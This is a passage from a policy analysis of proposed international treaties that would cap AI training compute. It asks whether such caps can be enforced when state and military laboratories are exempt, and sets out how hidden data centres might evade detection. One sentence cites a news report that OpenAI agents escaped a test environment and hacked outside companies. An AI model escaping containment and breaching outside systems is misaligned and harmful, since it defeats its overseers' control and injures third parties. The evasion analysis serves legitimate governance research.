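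The proposal sets no separate rule for armed forces. Since it makes all advanced development outside the consortium illegal, a military laboratory would have to stop too. But checks on cloud companies' customers would miss a signals-intelligence agency that trains models on its own computers, and export controls would not affect an agency in a member state that makes or already owns the chips. The only remaining safeguard is that member states are responsible for verifying each other's enforcement, and the proposal gives no method for doing so. It also leaves open whether a member's army could use the models that MAGIC produced.

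Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory could slow safety research, because many groups trying different approaches usually learn faster than one. To address this, they propose a variant in which fewer than ten coordinated laboratories each choose their own scientific direction. This would restore some variety but also give spies more sites to target.

They also say that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws it would need. This omission is the plan's main weakness, since a state that leads in AI has little obvious reason to hand its lead to a consortium. The only path they sketch starts with national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development, and these moratoriums would later become a treaty. An exemption is most tempting at the national stage, because a government that had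 just stopped its companies, and could not yet see what its rivals were doing, would be under pressure to let its own military laboratory continue until the treaty was ready.

### The treaty that would accompany MAGIC

*Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computing power, so that MAGIC's researchers could work without racing competitors. Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, drafted a treaty for such a cap, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The draft is much more explicit than MAGIC about armed forces. Under Article II, each state undertakes to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, whatever computing power they need.

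The words "possession and use" would cover much more than research. Microsoft's service for American intelligence agencies runs on GPT-4, so the agencies would have to switch it off and delete the model. None of the other plans would clearly require a state to give up a finished model.

Developers could continue training models with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP if they showed that they followed their own state's regulations, which might include outside audits and protection against theft. An intelligence agency training a model of this size would therefore answer to its own government.

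The treaty would rely at first on states reporting how many advanced chips they had in large concentrations, and where. States would recognise that the procedure must also be able to reveal undeclared sites, and would agree to negotiate a protocol for visits by independent evaluators. An international agency, also still to be negotiated, would enforce the rules and do its own research on controlling powerful AI. Until then, a government that suspected a secret military project would report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto a response.

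A state that wanted to cheat would leave its secret data centre off the declaration. Miotti offers the draft as a template, and the draft leaves this problem to later negotiations. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after two states had ratified it, and any state could withdraw on six months' notice by stating which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. These terms would help to get a treaty started, but a government that had closed its military laboratory would want its rival's declaration verified, and six months is little warning if the rival has kept its chips.

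### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a far more detailed plan in November 2025, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. The proposed agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving problems of alignment, or making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

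An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. David Abecassis, one of the plan's authors, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition between former rivals facing a common threat.

The rules bind governments directly. Under Article IV, each party agrees "to not conduct training runs" above the thresholds and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed when the agreement began. An army could, for example, adapt an old model to its own vocabulary, but could not use a very large amount of computing to make it much more capable.

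Training runs above 10²² FLOP and below the ceilings would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would check that the training code used only methods on an approved list, and the technical body's staff would examine the training data under supervision. If the NSA wanted to train a model on intercepted Chinese telephone calls using 10²³ FLOP, a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run inside an NSA building, and international staff would be entitled to look at the calls. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, and its notes list classified data among the contents that access rules should protect. Even so, it is hard to imagine the NSA submitting such a request, so the approval rule would probably work as a ban on secret training of this size. The agency could still train smaller models without approval.

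The technical body could authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe. Military work is not listed. A defence ministry could apply under the "other activities" category, but the United States and China could each veto the other's application.

### Military data centres and existing models

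The agreement does not ban the military use of existing AI. An army that used a 2025 model to plan supply routes or select targets could keep doing so. But the chips that run an old model can usually train a new one, so other states would want to know how the army was using its chips.

States would have 120 days to register every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit, and would update the register every 90 days. The limit would cover all supercomputers, presumably including those that simulate nuclear warheads and have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would then show whether a facility was training AI.

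Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Article VII therefore allows different methods at sensitive sites, which might have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". For example, inspectors might install low-bandwidth cables between an army's chips, which would let the army run a finished model but make large-scale training impractical with 2025 methods. The inspectors would not need to read the questions officers asked the model.

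This exemption changes how sites are inspected but leaves the limit itself the same. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off, and the article makes no exception for military ones. It admits that lighter inspections for some sites could weaken the agreement if other parties thought them unfair. Smaller countries might also object because the technical body would give everything it learned to the United States and China. India, for instance, would have to reveal its military data centres to both.

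### Researchers who work for the state

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. They cite an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the threshold for reporting a training run. A military laboratory that obeyed every training limit but kept improving its algorithms could therefore defeat the agreement.

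The agreement would ban or monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Parties could not do prohibited research, or fund or host it elsewhere. Work on specific applications would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The list of permitted applications includes no military examples, but a program that only detects mines would seem to qualify.

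American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the agreement makes no exception for government scientists. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Auditors could also work permanently inside organisations with a high risk of violations. The paper argues that such monitoring is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But that count comes mainly from the author lists of company papers, which would not include staff at a secret state laboratory.

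Insiders would have to make up for some of this. Article X protects whistleblowers, expressly including public officials, who report violations to the coalition or to any party. Governments may not dismiss or imprison them, and non-disclosure agreements do not bind them. Under that wording, an NSA employee could tell Chinese officials about an illegal training run, and the United States would have promised not to prosecute. This protection would be among the strongest deterrents to a secret state project, but it is also among the provisions least likely to survive negotiation with a security service.

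### What happens after a suspected violation?

Any party may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agrees, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, compared with 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

The voting rule makes this inspection procedure much weaker against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. In their draft, an inspection goes ahead only if the council approves it by consensus. The United States could therefore refuse an inspection of an undeclared NSA site, and China could block inspections of its army in the same way, while Britain or India would have no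 veto. This privilege would resemble that of the five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The veto would not cover declared facilities, where monitoring is continuous.

If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still rely on satellites, spies and defectors. If it had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, Article XII would let it act alone, normally after sanctions and other measures had failed. It could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. China would have promised not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear power might not keep that promise after foreign aircraft had bombed one of its military bases.

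A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to send away or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Miotti's treaty lacks this requirement, so a departing state would keep all of that hardware.

Critics may object that such a plan would help authoritarian governments, since it puts chips under state supervision and has officials keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they consider the present course more dangerous because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority and control by several countries. Their comparison of risks is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the rest of their argument that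 nobody is likely to control a superintelligence built with present methods. If they are right, the danger of one company ruling the world is smaller than they suggest, and the risk of extinction has to justify the new powers almost by itself.

In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They propose working towards it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and agree on binding limits only after that.

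### A coalition that builds AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought assumes that someone will build AGI and proposes that a coalition of democracies, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI", should do it. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought wants it to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Governments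 would replace the initial arrangement within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

In the plan's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty in its appendix would let them train any model up to 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. That limit is a thousand times the ceiling in the other two treaties and ten times the largest runs of 2025. For larger models, members would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The project's monopoly would therefore be mainly over AI that can improve AI, and a defence ministry could still develop powerful models for drones, code-breaking or intelligence analysis.

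The plan contains only a few remarks on military uses. Forethought hopes that a lead over competitors would mean "less competitive pressure to develop dangerous military applications", and that the project could ban especially dangerous uses. Countries that stayed outside but respected the limits would receive a promise that nobody would use the technology to violate their sovereignty. That promise would forbid members from using the project's AI to plan an invasion of these countries, but presumably not from using it to shoot down incoming missiles. The AI's basic instructions should also prevent it from being loyal to any single country, which would rule out a version that served only the Pentagon.

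Intelsat was the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought argues that it is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably serve mainly commercial purposes. However, Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1971 exempted separate satellites that a member used solely for national security, and the United States built its own military network. Forethought's draft treaty has no such exemption, but American negotiators could cite the precedent if they wanted one.

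### Who could restrain the United States?

Votes in Forethought's project would depend on shares. The United States would have 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that respected the rules 10 per cent. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Choosing the developer, deploying a model and enforcing the rules would need a two-thirds majority.

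The two-thirds rule restrains the United States less than it appears to. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would at first hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, already more than two-thirds. The same would be true if companies bought all the remaining shares. Forethought's summary adds a second condition, that two-thirds of the founding members agree, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. The draft treaty omits that condition, so negotiators would need to put it back.

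Under either version, the others could never outvote the United States to punish it for a secret military training run. Forethought relies on physical safeguards instead. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, and nobody could run it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These measures would make it harder for Washington to seize the project's AI, but they wouldn't apply to a separate model that an American agency trained on its own chips.

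The switches would also conflict with the vendor rule in NSPM-11, because the prime minister of New Zealand might be able to turn off the project's models even if the Pentagon had come to rely on them.

The most obvious objection to the plan is that it gives one country most of the power and leaves out most of the world's population. Forethought agrees that the membership is unjust, but replies that the United States would not join on terms less favorable to it, and that the likely alternative is American control with no foreign checks. Excluded countries may not accept that reasoning. For Americans who would rather build AGI alone, the plan offers shared costs, foreign talent and secure supplies of chips. Forethought also notes that countries like the Netherlands could threaten to withhold essential machines, though it considers such threats plausible mainly if governments come to believe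 that AGI is close.

### The four plans compared

| | Who may develop advanced AI | What the plan bans | Who inspects the state | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 moratorium** | Nobody | Large training runs and large chip clusters | No inspectorate described | No exception for military development |
| **MAGIC and its companion treaty** | The consortium | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere; the treaty also bans possession and use | Other members, by methods still to be negotiated | The treaty bans it above the limit |
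| **Halt led by the US and China** | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters, some research | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Existing models may continue, with lighter inspections at sensitive sites |
| **Intelsat for AGI** | The project, through companies it hires | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | The project, in which the US holds most votes | Allowed, except for dangerous uses and violations of sovereignty |

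The proposals would treat the same training run differently. Suppose a signals-intelligence agency wants to train its own language model with 10²³ FLOP. Under the treaty that accompanies MAGIC, it would follow its own government's regulations. Under the halt led by the United States and China, it would need a signature from each of them. Forethought's project would not even require the agency to report the run, which is ten thousand times too small. Yudkowsky's article gives no figure, so whether the agency could proceed would depend on where governments set the cap.

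If the same agency wanted to use 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a GPT-4-class model, both treaties with the lower ceiling would forbid it, while Forethought's would still allow it. A government willing to give up superintelligence, but that wants its spies to have their own good language model, would therefore find only Forethought's limit easy to accept. Under that limit, its rivals would have to accept that the agency's chips, data and methods stayed secret until a training run reached 10²⁷ FLOP.

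## Can limits on AI be enforced if state laboratories are exempt?

A ceiling on training compute works only if someone notices when a developer breaks it. An exemption for state security research makes some runs above the ceiling legal, so a developer with an illegal run can claim that the work was military.

### How exempt work escapes a limit

Suppose a country bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP but exempts work for its armed forces and intelligence services. A company that wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP could sign a contract to supply the defence ministry with a "cyber-defence model", and the run would be exempt. The training would hardly need to change, because a model that can analyse code for the army can also do it for a bank. An inspector who doubted the label would have to show what the company intended, and the ministry would have little reason to help.

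The government could then classify the computers. A data centre might run civilian jobs in one hall and a defence project in another. Once the ministry declares the second hall secret, inspectors can no longer check what runs there, or perhaps even how many chips it holds. This also weakens checks on the rest of the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that inspectors can verify a limit by accounting for all large-scale computing and confirming that permitted work explains all of it. An exempt hall leaves a gap in the accounts that inspectors can't measure.

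The results of exempt research may reach civilian use. A finished model is a file, so a contractor that keeps a copy could build it into a commercial product or use its answers to train a smaller model. Secret government software has reached the public before. In 2019 the NSA publicly released Ghidra, its tool for taking software apart. In 2017 hackers published attack tools stolen from the agency, and within a month criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

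Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Reservists from civilian technology companies reportedly helped Israel's Unit 8200 build its language model, and presumably returned to their jobs afterwards. Secrecy laws can stop an engineer from taking documents home, but the engineer will still remember which training method failed. The MAGIC proposal addresses this risk by barring staff from working on similar projects after they leave.

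Even if nothing leaks, a rival state can't tell permitted work from forbidden work, because military and commercial training runs use the same chips and electricity. If the rival finds an unregistered cluster of chips, the government can say the army owns it, and the rival has to decide whether to believe that claim. A cautious rival will probably claim its own exemption.

Most of this is inference. No government has yet enforced a ceiling on training, so nobody has needed to evade one.

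Research on how civilian rules affect the military is better developed. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cheverton (2025) warns that "carve-out boundaries can, at best, be porous" because AI has both civilian and military uses. She is concerned that civilian rules will constrain armed forces that are formally exempt. If a regulator restricts general-purpose models, for example, the army's suppliers may sell only restricted ones. Courts may interpret civilian laws in ways that limit what an agency can do or make it liable for harm. Compliance can also add costs and security risks, such as when a hostile state gains access to a register of the commercial models on which secret tools depend.

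If AI models are general enough for civilian rules to affect the army's supply, as Cheverton argues, then the army's versions are also general enough to be valuable in civilian markets. This supports the conclusion that military work leaks into civilian products, which is the direction that matters most for a ceiling, though Cheverton does not argue this. The study, sponsored by the defence AI company Primer, lists possible effects but does not measure how often they occur. It recommends that defence bodies take part in civilian rule-making and adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools. If they did, a company would have less to gain from relabelling its work as military, at least where the rules concern safety testing rather than a ban.

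### What a large training run looks like from outside

How easily outsiders can detect a training run depends mainly on how many chips it uses at once. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives figures for a planned cluster of 2,048 H100 chips that imply a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta reported using 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed when it trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model. At 40 per cent of peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

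Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts (MW), or about 150 MW with their servers and network, which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1 kilowatt per chip, so the true total may be closer to 100 MW.

A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for larger runs.

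| Training compute | Chips | Time | Power at 1.5 kW a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 290 days | 15 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 50,000 | 290 days | 75 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 4 years | 15 MW |

The smallest of these runs would be very hard to find. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres at least that large, not counting other buildings with similar cooling and electricity use.

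A data centre with 10,000 chips usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which looks odd beside such a small building. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat 10,000 chips as roughly the size below which detection becomes much harder. They note that this figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

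A site with 50,000 chips would be conspicuous unless hidden. A state could avoid attention by using only 10,000, but the training run would then take four years, by which time the model might be out of date. The need to avoid detection would therefore slow a secret project more than prevent it. Still, even 10,000 chips could do about five times the computing that outside estimates give for GPT-4's training in under ten months.

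Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals its data centres. Public records give a loose upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained.

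Hiding a large data centre would be expensive. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed, where cold water would carry away the heat. Supplying power would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to fix network faults by hand. The state would also need shipyards able to build submarine hulls, which only 14 to 17 countries have, and specialised cable ships, whose movements outsiders can usually track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the data centre as some other industrial site.

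An exempt agency could build a 75 MW data centre openly. Foreign satellites would photograph the cooling towers, but the images would not show whether the chips were training a new model, running an old one or simulating nuclear warheads. Outsiders could therefore locate an exempt run on 50,000 chips without being able to tell what it was for, whereas the difficulty with a run on 1,000 chips is finding the building.

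Exempting even a small share of chips could free a large number of them. If all 20.2 million chips were as fast as an H100, a 1 per cent exemption would free about 200,000, enough to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks.

### Why a fixed ceiling gets weaker

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall for their treaty, which is near the middle of that range. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the yearly factor had risen to about four.

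These rates lead to very different results after five years. The table starts from a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

| Compute requirement halves every | Compute needed after five years | H100s needed to train it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5 × 10²² FLOP | About 50 |
| 8 months | 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 |
| 5 months | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1, which would finish in a week |

On the middle estimate, someone could train the model with fewer than 16 H100s, the number that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. The projection is rough, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how dangerous they are, and because progress may slow, especially if governments restrict research on algorithms. But even on the slowest estimate, a ceiling that stays at 10²⁴ FLOP would in five years allow models that would take about 2 × 10²⁵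 FLOP to train with today's methods.

Regulators could keep lowering the ceiling, but illegal training runs would then fit in smaller buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement. Regulators could still track new chips and watch known data centres, though at greater cost. Four of the eight proposals they compare set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest is much easier to enforce today, since a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach it, but it also permits far more powerful models.

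An exemption makes it harder to choose the right ceiling. Regulators have to know how efficient the best training methods are to decide how far to lower it. If a secret laboratory that is free to keep experimenting has the best methods, regulators will work from published ones and set the ceiling too high. If the secret methods then leak, every civilian developer could suddenly do more within the legal limit.

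Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit can hold indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread. An exempt laboratory could use that time to work on defences only if it told someone outside what it had learned.

### Which checks still work at a classified site?

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect illegal AI training or data centres and group them by whose cooperation they require. Baker and colleagues describe six, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement even if the others failed. Neither study deals separately with classified sites, but the cooperation each method needs is a good guide to whether it would work there.

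**Satellites and electricity data** need the least cooperation. They can reveal that a large classified data centre exists and roughly how big it is. A state can make one harder to detect by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power plant, where its electricity use is less noticeable. Aircraft could take closer pictures, but a state can close its airspace. None of these methods shows what the chips are computing.

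**Chip registers** rely on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that perhaps three factories produce the main component of every leading AI chip. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to its destination, even a military base, so they would know how many chips the base had received without going inside.

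Older chips are harder to register because millions are already in use. Inspectors would also have to check periodically that registered chips had not moved. Arms control offers a model for inspecting secret sites. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Counting chips in a military data centre would be similar, and managed access could keep inspectors from seeing what was on the screens.

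**Features built into the chips** could provide much more detail. A chip might run only approved system software, keep a record of its work and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A technique called confidential computing could let inspectors test the model and learn only whether it passed. An intelligence agency might tolerate this because its data would stay on site.

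The agency might also be able to defeat it. Present chips are probably not secure against a state that owns them and can take them apart. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. If existing chips were unsuitable, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Wasil and colleagues say the closest precedent is some Nvidia graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Miners, who had far fewer resources than the NSA, eventually got round the restriction.

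**Separate devices attached to the chips** avoid some of these security problems. Network taps could record samples of the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the chips were doing more work than their owner had declared. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of a training run on a small set of computers in a room that both sides guard, with the host controlling what information leaves. But they would need some of the training data, and a signals-intelligence agency would probably refuse to load intercepted calls onto a foreign inspector's computers, even in a guarded room. Classified sites are therefore more likely to use power meters.

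Measurements from outside the chip are imprecise. If a military site has 50,000 chips and the meters could be wrong by 5 per cent, the agency could divert the equivalent of 2,500 chips unnoticed, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The meters also need more research, and the most accurate checks might require a meter for every chip.

Inspections need no new technology, although they work better with chips that keep reliable logs. Inspectors need the suspected state's permission to enter, and an exemption gives that state a legal reason to refuse. Even if it agrees, it may hide equipment or falsify records before they arrive. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, makes the general point that states are reluctant to reveal the full extent of their military capabilities.

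**Staff** could reveal almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are relatively ready to use, and suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person so that managers can't cut off contact. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and any one of that many people might object to an illegal project. Financial rewards could encourage them to report it. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people shared $83 million after reporting the bank Merrill Lynch.

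These programmes would work less well at an intelligence agency. Its employees have passed loyalty checks and can go to prison for disclosing secrets, and a payment from a foreign inspectorate would look like payment for spying. Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years even though it employed tens of thousands of people. An AI project needs far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect that number to fall further if AI takes over more of the engineering.

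**National intelligence services** can investigate a classified site without its owner's consent. Scher and colleagues consider them especially useful for learning whether state projects obtain chips through unofficial channels. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such services. But an intelligence service may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source, so other countries have to take its word, and countries with weak services depend on countries with strong ones.

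| Method | What it could show about a classified site | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity data | That the site exists, and its approximate size | Yes for large sites, unless a state hides them well |
| Chip register | How many new chips it received | Largely, but older chips are a gap |
| Features built into chips | Whether training followed the rules | No, they need better security |
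| Network taps and power meters | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | No, they need development and testing |
| Inspections | The number of chips, and any records the host shows | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees know and will reveal | Yes, but with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Yes, but with uncertain results |

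With current methods, outsiders have a reasonable chance of learning that a large military data centre exists and how many new chips went into it, but little chance of learning what it trains unless an insider tells them. An exemption that depends on the number of chips is therefore much easier to check than one that depends on the purpose of the work.

### Would a ban without exemptions be easier to enforce?

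A defender of exemptions can reply that removing them would not by itself close a secret state laboratory, because universal rules also depend on states to police themselves. A government that wants such a laboratory will not prosecute its own spies for running one, whatever the treaty says. In his talk, Scher admits that verifying whether another country is making its citizens report their chips is "kind of hard to do." Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

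An exemption that a state honors might even be easier to monitor than a ban that it secretly breaks. If a country declares a military site with 1,000 H100s and lets inspectors count them, its rivals know that the site can do at most about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year at normal training speeds. They cannot make that estimate if the country signs a total ban and hides the same number of chips in an office block. The record of the chemical weapons treaty, which has a small declared allowance for protective research, gives this argument some support, although the inspections probably mattered more than the allowance.

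The reply fails for the kind of exemption that exists in law today. The EU's exemption does not limit the number of chips or require an agency to declare where it works. Under such a rule, outsiders would learn no more about an exempt laboratory than about an illegal one under a ban, and they would lose the right to object if they found it.

A declared site could also help a state cheat elsewhere. It would give the government trained staff, a reason to buy chips and an explanation for secrecy, all of which a hidden project needs. A universal ban would make each of these suspicious, so it has an advantage over exemptions even if some states break it. That advantage is greatest for large projects, which leave the most evidence, and smallest for a run on 1,000 chips, which nobody is likely to find under either rule.

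Whether an allowance reduces cheating depends on what the government wants it for. An agency that wants a model to translate intercepted calls might need only 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could supply in three days. But a government that believes the side with the most powerful model will win the next war will want more computing power than its rival, and no allowance that both sides accept can provide that advantage.

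## Would an exemption or central control speed up AI development or slow it down?

Officials usually argue that their country has to stay ahead in AI. If companies ever faced a cap on AI development, exempting state research would be the obvious way to stay ahead.

### The security case for exemption

The main argument is that rivals will not stop. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The American Enterprise Institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel,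 Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that a large lead would help with safety. If the United States is well ahead, it can use part of its lead to make its systems safe at the most dangerous moment, but if it is only just ahead, it cannot risk stopping. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this argument assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

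A government can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still decide to build it. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, give an example in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). In it, American officials estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds one if they don't. A Chinese superintelligence would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and the officials consider these outcomes equally bad. Building one then looks less risky than holding back. But if inspections in China brought the 20 per cent figure below 10, holding back would be safer.

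The argument from defence is easier to accept because it does not require anyone to win a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A hostile state could use similar agents on purpose. If a ceiling kept the defenders' models well below the attackers', a security agency would have to protect hospitals and power stations against methods it had never been able to test. For defence, though, the agency only needs a model about as good as the attackers', not one better than everyone else's.

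The last argument is that secret work cannot go through public review. An agency might train a model on software flaws it has found in a rival's air-defence network. If a regulator published the model's test results, the rival could work out which flaws to repair. This is a good reason to keep the results secret, but a weak reason to skip review. American judges have reviewed secret surveillance requests in a closed court since 1978, and a closed panel could review training runs.

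Much of the case therefore depends on what rivals are doing, and the evidence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They do not see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They also warn that China may start to race if American officials keep insisting that it already is. However, a well-hidden military programme would leave few public signs, so their evidence is stronger on China's companies and stated policy than on its military.

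### Could a state push the frontier forward alone?

If a government stopped private AI training but exempted its own, the pace of AI development would depend on the state's own laboratories. They currently lack the money and chips to match the companies.

The armed forces mostly buy access to AI models that others have paid to develop. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four leading AI developers were worth up to $200 million each. It requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 financial year, most of it for drones and other vehicles. In early 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined total of more than $300 billion that year, largely on data centres, and they have since increased their plans.

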